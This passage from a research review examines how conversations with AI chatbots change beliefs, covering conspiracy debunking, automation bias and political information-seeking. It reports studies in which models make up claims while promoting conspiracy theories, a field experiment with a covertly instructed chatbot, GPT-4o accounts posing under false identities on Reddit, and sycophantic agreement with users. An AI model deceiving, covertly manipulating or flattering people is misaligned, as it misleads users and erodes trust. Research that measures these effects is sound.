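Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this idea because many psychologists have thought that people adopt them to meet a need, such as control or certainty, in which case facts should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never seen evidence that addressed their particular reasons. Two people may both believe there was a plot to kill John F. Kennedy, one because of the path of a bullet and the other because of a missing document, and a general rebuttal might address neither reason.

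The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model each participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue against the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

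In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their original confidence, but most still believed it. In the first experiment, 27.4% of them dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to how they saw the world.

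The effect also lasted. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the end of the conversation. Changes in opinion about policy seem to fade much faster. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the effect of talking to GPT-4o had gone after a month. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate, whereas someone who has learned why the shadows in a moon photograph look odd may never hear a new argument about them.

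A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and their belief did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence that the conversations did not simply wear people down, since it comes from only about 26 people and the result may be due to the AI recognising that the conspiracies were real.

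Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises a warning that *Science* published in June 2026 about the paper by Costello and colleagues. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. They posted corrected data in September. Their main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%, with the effect still present after two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks secure, though some of the exact figures above may change.

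The method also works on beliefs closely tied to people's politics or prejudices. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election. Talking to the AI reduced their confidence more than simply being told they were wrong, and those with the strongest beliefs moved furthest. Arguments tailored to a person's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their evidence. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversation reduced their belief in the theory and made those who had disliked Jews somewhat more favourable towards them.

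Speed might matter as much as persuasiveness. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, recalls that in 2020 people carried out scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment because they thought 5G masts were spreading the coronavirus. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, therefore studied conspiracy theories that had just appeared. They ran one experiment with 789 people in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and found that conversations with an AI can weaken such beliefs before they become established.

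### Whether people trust the machine or the facts

Participants might have listened to the chatbot because they see machines as impartial, or because it is less embarrassing to admit a mistake to one. If so, the results would reflect deference to AI more than the effect of evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people, and told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other unfounded beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims. Neither the label nor a more human style of writing made a significant difference.

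However, the label "expert" is ambiguous. Of the people who saw it, 45% later described their partner in words that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a clearer label and found a different result. They told some participants that they would be debating a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points in this group but by only 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

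The gap may partly be an artefact of who was excluded. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of those told it was. If people who spotted the AI were also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was, although they did resemble the rest in age, education and initial belief. Ballot and colleagues explain the gap differently, suggesting that health matters more to people personally or that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study.

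Both studies count against the idea that these conversations work because people defer to machines. But some kinds of distrust do reduce a chatbot's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a study in which an LLM tried to correct people's misconceptions after some of them had read that such models are politically biased. The stronger version of this message lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the AI was by 0.31 SD and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their own opinions again. A politician who attacks chatbots as partisan could therefore weaken their ability to correct his supporters' misconceptions, whether or not the accusation is fair.

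### Talking people into conspiracy theories

If people respond to what look like facts, an AI might persuade them just as effectively with invented ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so studying undecided people allowed a fairer comparison of the two directions.

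The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the AI's claims that were false when it argued for the theory. In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the AI to make things up.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
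| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI could lie, truth had no consistent advantage in changing average beliefs. This fits the information account of persuasion, because people cannot check a dozen claims during a conversation. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and their trust in AI rose more. Part of the reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that promoted those theories was also agreeing with them.

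A fifth model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Standard GPT-4o also had its developer's safeguards, but it promoted conspiracy theories almost as readily as the version without them. Chatbots therefore vary a lot in whether they will mislead people on request, and how new or capable a model is doesn't by itself determine whether it will.

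The third row of the table gives the results when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This left debunking about as effective but cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version. There are fewer accurate arguments for a false claim than for a true one, so true claims have an advantage, but only when the other side doesn't lie.

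True facts can still mislead, so the advantage is only partial. An AI might correctly say that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, without mentioning that nothing connects those experiments to the conspiracy theory under discussion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points in the third. An agreeable chatbot that selects facts to suit its user creates the same problem, and fact-checkers would find little wrong in either case.

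### What the two sets of experiments leave open

The 2024 experiments involved people who already believed a conspiracy theory, while the 2026 experiments involved people who were undecided, so the results are less symmetrical than the similar numbers suggest. Nobody has shown that an AI can persuade a confident sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory as easily as it can weaken a believer's belief in one.

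We also don't know whether the false beliefs would last. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues told participants straight afterwards that the AI had misled them, and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that people can recover when the deception is revealed and corrected, but outside an experiment, someone who set up a chatbot to deceive people would not do either.

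Truth also had some advantage in how far individuals changed their minds. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False arguments tended to leave people thinking the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking more often led them to give it up.

Debunking and promoting a theory differed most clearly in how they changed what people said they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9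 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no clear change, even though these three models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

People may be more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If real behaviour follows the same pattern, debunking could help public discussion more than promoting false claims harms it, even if both are equally persuasive in private. But participants only stated their intentions, and the few who do post false claims can reach a very large audience.

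### Looking up political facts

Many more people ask a chatbot for information than ask it to argue them out of a belief. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in the UK, in which as many as 32% of chatbot users had used one to look for political information in the week before the 2024 general election.

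The UK AI Security Institute describes a series of randomised trials, with 2,858 participants, that tested how researching a topic with a chatbot affects people's knowledge of it. Participants first rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Knowledge of the researched topics rose by almost exactly the same amount with both tools.

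The result is evidence against the common fear that chatbots would spread errors among voters who consult them. It gives less support to the stronger claim that AI improves beliefs, because people could have learned as much from a search engine. And the test measured whether people could recognise a true claim, which doesn't require much understanding.

Experiments on understanding have been less favourable to AI. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people and finds that those who learn from an LLM's summary risk developing shallower knowledge than those who search the web, even when both see the same core facts. The explanation is that searchers have to find sources and combine them themselves. This resembles the worry that AI reduces how much people reason, although the loss here is in what people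 learn, not in their ability to learn.

*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge* reports that people who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more than people who used Google News, but were worse at telling true information from misinformation. Google News is a collection of news stories rather than a general search engine, and the stories GPT-4o found were less relevant. The two studies' results may therefore differ as much because of what each compared the chatbot with as because of the chatbot itself.

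Pooling results like these will make them easier to weigh. Velez and colleagues cite one project that aims to do this, the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs.

### Better wording in a political argument

AI can also help people talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about US gun regulation and gave one member of some pairs an AI assistant. Before that person sent a message, the assistant could suggest rewording it, for example by restating what the partner had said, acknowledging the partner's feelings or using more polite language. The person could send the suggestion, edit it or keep their own words. The preprint, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), compares the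 assistant to a trained human moderator, with the advantage that it can step in before a message is sent.

People whose partners had the assistant said the conversation was better. Both members of the pair also became more willing to let their opponents express and argue for their views in public. Nobody's position on the policy changed. Supporters of this kind of tool see that as an advantage, because the assistant improved the exchange without pushing people to either side. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, slanted suggestions did shift opinions. An assistant that rewords someone's own point exposes them to fewer new arguments than one that supplies the next point.

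However, participants rated how the conversation felt, which is a poor guide to how well they reasoned. Two people can politely restate each other's views without either giving a good reason. The partner may also have credited the person using the software with patience that came from the software, and might think less of them in a later conversation without it.

### A machine that drafts common ground

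Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave AI a larger role in a system they described in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. It produces a statement that a small group can support, in these steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the country should lower its voting age.
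2. An LLM reads all the opinions and drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes, combines them and shows the group the winning statement.
5. Members write criticisms of the statement, and the system drafts and ranks new versions that take the criticisms into account.
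6. Members judge the revised statement.

The third step requires a draft to do well in the predicted rankings of the whole group. A chatbot asked for a summary, by contrast, might write one that pleases whoever gave the longest answer.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one comparison, the researchers picked a member of each group at random to write statements as a human mediator, and the others chose between that person's statement and the machine's without knowing which was which. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and their positions on the issues moved closer together during the process. The preference was modest, and because the human mediators were ordinary participants, a professional mediator might well have done better than the machine.

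Tessler and colleagues compared the wording of the statements with the wording of individual opinions, because a system designed to win approval could easily write up the majority's opinion and ignore everyone else. The successful statements kept to the majority's position but included points from people who disagreed with it. The round of criticism gives dissenters a second chance to be heard, although they still rely on the machine to represent them accurately.

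### Why agreement is not enough

A group can agree on a statement just because it is vague. Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing a street to cars, because two fear for their shops and three for their children. They might all accept that "the council should balance safety with the needs of local business", which doesn't settle whether to close the street. Searching for the statement with the widest approval tends to favour such wording, even if the participants find it clear and informative.

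The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. If every neighbour wrongly believed that traffic had doubled, the machine could turn the mistake into a well-written group statement, and their agreement would make it look more credible. The members don't talk to each other either. They send opinions and criticisms to the machine and get a statement back, so they may never hear about the experience behind a neighbour's objection. Many theorists of deliberation think that answering one another is the part that improves people's judgement. On their view, the machine is good for finding out what a group can accept but is only a partial substitute for discussion.

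To answer this objection, researchers would have to assess the reasons people give, for instance with the version of the Discourse Quality Index that Li and colleagues used for three-person chats. Ideally, they would also test whether members could explain the other side's case afterwards and whether they knew more about the facts. If agreement increased without any improvement on those measures, it would look more like compromise or politeness, which can still be valuable when neighbours have to live together.

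### One adviser for many people

Another objection is that people who consult the same AI, whether individually or in groups, may all make the same mistake, whereas independent mistakes partly cancel out.

If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. An experiment that tested people one by one would not detect this loss in group accuracy.

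Using different AI systems would help only if they made different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. So the five people in the example would gain less than they might expect from each using a different chatbot.

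AI assistance can also make people's ideas and phrasing more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the assisted stories to be better on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Similarly, Bhat and colleagues' analysis of slanted writing assistants found that people were more likely to write about topics the assistant had raised. If residents used AI to write comments to their council, it might receive a thousand letters making the same three points and mistake them for a thousand separate judgements.

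This is good evidence that AI can make what people write more alike, but weaker evidence that it narrows what they believe. Supporters of this view also want some narrowing. A chatbot that persuades people that the moon landings happened reduces the variety of opinion without losing anything of value. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose in tasks with a correct answer. Narrowing is most dangerous when nobody yet knows the answer and a group depends on its members noticing different things, as a jury or a team of doctors does with an unusual case.

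## The view that influence is small in ordinary use

In nearly every experiment on chatbots and opinion, researchers paid people to have a particular conversation. Some political scientists and communication researchers accept the results but doubt that they show much about daily life, because few people would have had those conversations otherwise. Someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes, for example, doesn't see the arguments about the minimum wage that might change their mind.

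Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks several bottlenecks limit AI persuasion. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder to shift a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, an LLM costs a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. An LLM writes arguments very cheaply, so most of its cost per voter is presumably spent getting voters into the conversation.

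This argument is older than AI. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments on communication found large changes of opinion while surveys of real audiences found hardly any. One reason he gave was that people in an experiment get the whole message whether or not it interests them, whereas real audiences choose what to follow and often already agree with it. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections. Their best estimate was that campaigning had zero effect on people's choice of candidate.

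Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models. He argues that if the models were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, we should be able to see the results. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness. But few people have measured AI persuasion outside experiments, and a successful covert campaign would be hard to see, so the lack of visible effects is fairly weak evidence that AI's influence is small.

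### How often politics comes up

Records of what people ask chatbots are better evidence. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, over one week. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for.

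However, a topic that is rare among conversations can still come up for a fairly large share of people. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, about a third of people who had ten chatbot conversations a week would have at least one about an election in eight weeks. The true share is probably lower, because people who are interested in politics have these conversations more often than others. But in Luettgau and colleagues' British survey, as many as 32% of chatbot users had used one to look up political information in the week before the 2024 election.

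Political conversations also become more common around elections, when they matter most. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the conversation was about judicial races or ballot measures. Voters often know little about those contests. Hause Lin and colleagues tested only one ballot measure, on psychedelic drugs, and found that chatbots influenced views on it much more easily than views of Harris or Trump.

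### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The incident was too blatant to persuade many people, but a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side. Velez and colleagues tested this subtler kind of bias in the most thorough field experiment on the question so far.

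They built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and sent invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, those who already used a chatbot could bring over their preferences from it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, with payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

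- 1,422 used a chatbot that covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income;
- 1,106 used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction;
- 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The hidden instruction was to mention basic income in passing, with a sentence or two for or against it, when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening came up.

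The researchers tried to make persuasion easy. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. But after five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, only 60% had seen a mention by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

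Among the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). The open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as far. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building, although a single weekly question could easily miss a shift this small.

### Assignment and exposure

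The figure of 0.034 SD compares everyone assigned the altered chatbot with everyone who was not, so it includes many people who never saw an argument about basic income. This is the right figure for judging what a company would achieve by altering its chatbot in this way.

The effect of exposure is how much the arguments changed the views of the people who encountered them. Researchers can't measure this by comparing those people with everyone else, because people who talk to a chatbot about money and jobs may differ in other ways from people who don't. Velez and colleagues instead estimated it from the effect of being assigned the altered chatbot. Among people who completed the final survey, having the altered chatbot raised the share who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because the chatbot sometimes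 mentioned basic income without arguing its side. If the altered chatbot had no effect on anyone it didn't argue with, the whole average shift came from about 51 people in every 100. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07, and the researchers' own estimate is 0.068.

| Who the figure describes | Shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the covert chatbot | 0.034 SD |
| Those it argued with at least once | 0.068 SD |
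| Those it argued with at least once, if a suitable opening came up in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| Those who had one open conversation | 0.36 SD |

The second row is a problem for the simplest version of the sceptics' case, which is that influence is small because persuasive conversations are rare. If that were the only reason, the people who had one would have moved by about 0.36 SD, and the average for the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD. The 49% of people who heard no argument therefore explain a halving of the effect, and the remaining fivefold difference arose among people who did hear one.

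A passing mention is a much weaker attempt at persuasion than a conversation about the subject. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in each covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. Repetition did not make up for this. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

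Timing probably matters too. People who had the open conversation answered the survey questions straight afterwards, while the others might not have seen basic income mentioned for weeks. For people who had a suitable opening less than a day before the survey, the estimate is twice the overall one (third row of the table). It falls to 0.087 SD when the period is extended to a week, so the effect seems to fade within days. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the groups afterwards and people sorted themselves into them by what they talked about.

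We also don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the contest between AI and elite debaters, most of the AI's effect had faded at a follow-up months later. If the effect on attitudes to basic income faded similarly, the tenfold gap would have narrowed.

### When the subject did come up

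A side experiment on the same service tested the effect of covert persuasion when people discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave half the enrolled participants a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue, if social media came up, that it benefits mental health. The other half's chatbot was told to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid everyone to discuss social media with their chatbot.

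The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, close to the shifts produced by slanted autocomplete. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.10 SD. Over the next several surveys it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD, which was mostly too small to be statistically significant. After nine weeks it was about zero.

The side experiment was not preregistered, and people's views on social media may be easier to change than their views on basic income. Still, hidden persuasion had about five times as much effect in the side experiment as in the main one, and more than half of that effect remained after three weeks. The effect in the main experiment was therefore small mostly because people were talking about something else, not because the persuasion was hidden.

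### Whether people noticed

Velez and colleagues argue that doing this would hurt a company's business. People who used the covertly modified chatbot rated it 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher for seeming biased than people who used the unmodified version rated theirs. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These differences are only a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so most participants may have noticed nothing. People also didn't act on their doubts, trusting the service as much as the other groups did and sending about as many messages. The study had warned participants about possible persuasion, so they may also have been more watchful than ordinary customers. The experiment gives some reason to think covert persuasion would annoy users, but no reason to think many would leave.

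A company could avoid detection by being more restrained, but that would make the persuasion weaker still. If it argued harder, more people would notice. The open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far and raised ratings of bias about ten times as much.

### Advice that people liked and did not follow

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that nobody has told to persuade them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested this case. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. Those who received advice were told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but over a third of those with a human adviser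 didn't believe it. The final sample, including the human advisers, was 572 people.

People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 SD or more on each, and it wrote about eight times as many words as they did. But people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

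This experiment is a useful warning against treating people's opinions of an adviser as a measure of its influence, but it is less convincing as evidence that AI advice has no effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10, about a third of what people gave without advice, or raised them by about £1. The groups, of about 150 people each, were too small to rule out either effect.

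The result also looks very different from that of the fundraising experiment Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, where AI raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. The sums in that experiment were much smaller and, more importantly, its AI was told to raise money, while Maier and colleagues told theirs only to stay on topic.

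Without a goal of its own, the AI seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Questioning a model on its own could therefore give a poor idea of the advice it gives people.

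### Judges, officials and risk scores

Political persuasion may be rare, but some people see an algorithm's advice in almost every case they handle. American courts, for example, have long used risk scores, which estimate statistically how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. These scores are much simpler than LLMs, but judges have used them for real decisions, so they provide some of the best field evidence on whether professionals follow a machine's advice.

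Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first circulated in 2019. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges also systematically departed from the scores by being lenient to young defendants, who tended to have high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

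In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score made little difference to the decisions overall. The trial covered only one county, and a score can't change a decision if it matches the judge's existing view. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that judges simply do what an algorithm recommends.

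These judges behaved very differently from the participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, who followed a moderately biased AI almost exactly. One likely reason is that the judges had their own views about their goals. Many think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, whatever the risk of reoffending. The participants in the hiring experiment had no such reason to disagree with the AI, because they had four minutes to choose between equally good candidates they didn't know.

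A small average effect can hide a harmful one. Suppose an algorithm recommends harsher treatment for ten people from a minority group and milder treatment for another ten. An official who accepts only the harsh recommendations has followed the algorithm half the time, which looks like healthy independence, but every change has gone against the minority. Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

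Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, on decisions about teachers' contracts. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

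This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

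There is some evidence of selective adherence in real courts. Kentucky law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found in 2019 that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

All this evidence concerns tools that give a score or a brief recommendation. An LLM can write a reasoned draft of the decision, which might be harder to reject. In the more recent PreA trial, the chatbot barely changed physicians' notes, which fits the sceptics' view. But like the court studies, the trial could easily have missed occasional errors.

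### How far the argument from rarity goes

The basic-income experiment tested one policy and one cautious instruction. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. But they note that a company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources, either of which might work better than a line added to its instructions.

Even a very small effect could matter in a close election. The covert chatbot changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, although this estimate was not statistically significant. If votes moved as easily and a fifth of voters used the chatbot, vote shares would change by 0.2 points and the gap between two candidates by 0.4. That is more than Joe Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia, which was about a quarter of a point. But votes for president are probably much harder to change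 than opinions on basic income. The chatbot also argued against whatever each participant believed, whereas someone trying to help one candidate could gain votes only from people who didn't already support that candidate. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions, which none of these experiments measured.

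AI has apparently persuaded people outside paid surveys at least once. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly posted replies by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The anonymous accounts were more successful at changing people's minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. Some used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor, and these invented credentials may partly explain the result. People also go to that forum to ask for arguments against their views, so the AI already had their attention.

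People who ask a chatbot for advice also give it their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a California voter faced with 61 candidates for governor, who uploaded his ballot and asked Claude to suggest the candidates closest to his values. A voter like this doesn't have to come across a persuasive message by chance, because he has asked for a recommendation. That recommendation could be slanted even without a hidden instruction from the company. Campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots use more readily, such as bullet points, hoping for more favourable answers. Anthropic's figures suggest that few users ask for recommendations like this, but those who do may have the least information of their own.

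A chatbot can be sycophantic about any subject, including a job, a quarrel or a rash, so the argument that political conversations are rare doesn't apply to sycophancy. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. This comparison is fairer than Cheng and colleagues' comparison with replies on Reddit, where people expect to argue, because the AI and human advisers in Maier and colleagues' experiment had similar instructions and discussed the same decision.

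This agreement could have done harm even though average donations didn't change, because an agreeable adviser could push generous and less generous people further apart without changing the average. The basic-income experiment doesn't test the effect of agreement, since its chatbot argued against what people already thought. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment is the closest to a field test of sycophancy. It found that people didn't grow more certain but became somewhat less satisfied with other people.

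## Whether following AI advice is a mistake

In most experiments on automation bias, adopting any wrong answer from an AI counts as an error. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this standard is unfair. They argue that it is rational to follow an adviser that is right more often than we are, even though we will inevitably adopt some of its mistakes.

Suppose a gardener has to say whether each of 100 plants has a fungal infection. She is right 60% of the time, an app is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both will be right about 48 plants and both wrong about 8. Only the app will be right about another 32, and only the gardener about the remaining 12. If she always follows the app, she gets 80 plants right instead of 60, but she gets 12 wrong that she would have got right on her own. In an experiment on automation bias, each of those 12 would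 count against her.

If she tried to be more independent by overruling the app in half of their 44 disagreements, without knowing which of them was right, she would get only 70 plants right. To beat 80, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. The dispute is largely about whether people can do this, and whether it is fair to blame them when they can't.

### Judging a decision by its result

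*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, names two standards for judging whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Under outcome-graded reliance, people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Under strategy-graded reliance, they should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would.

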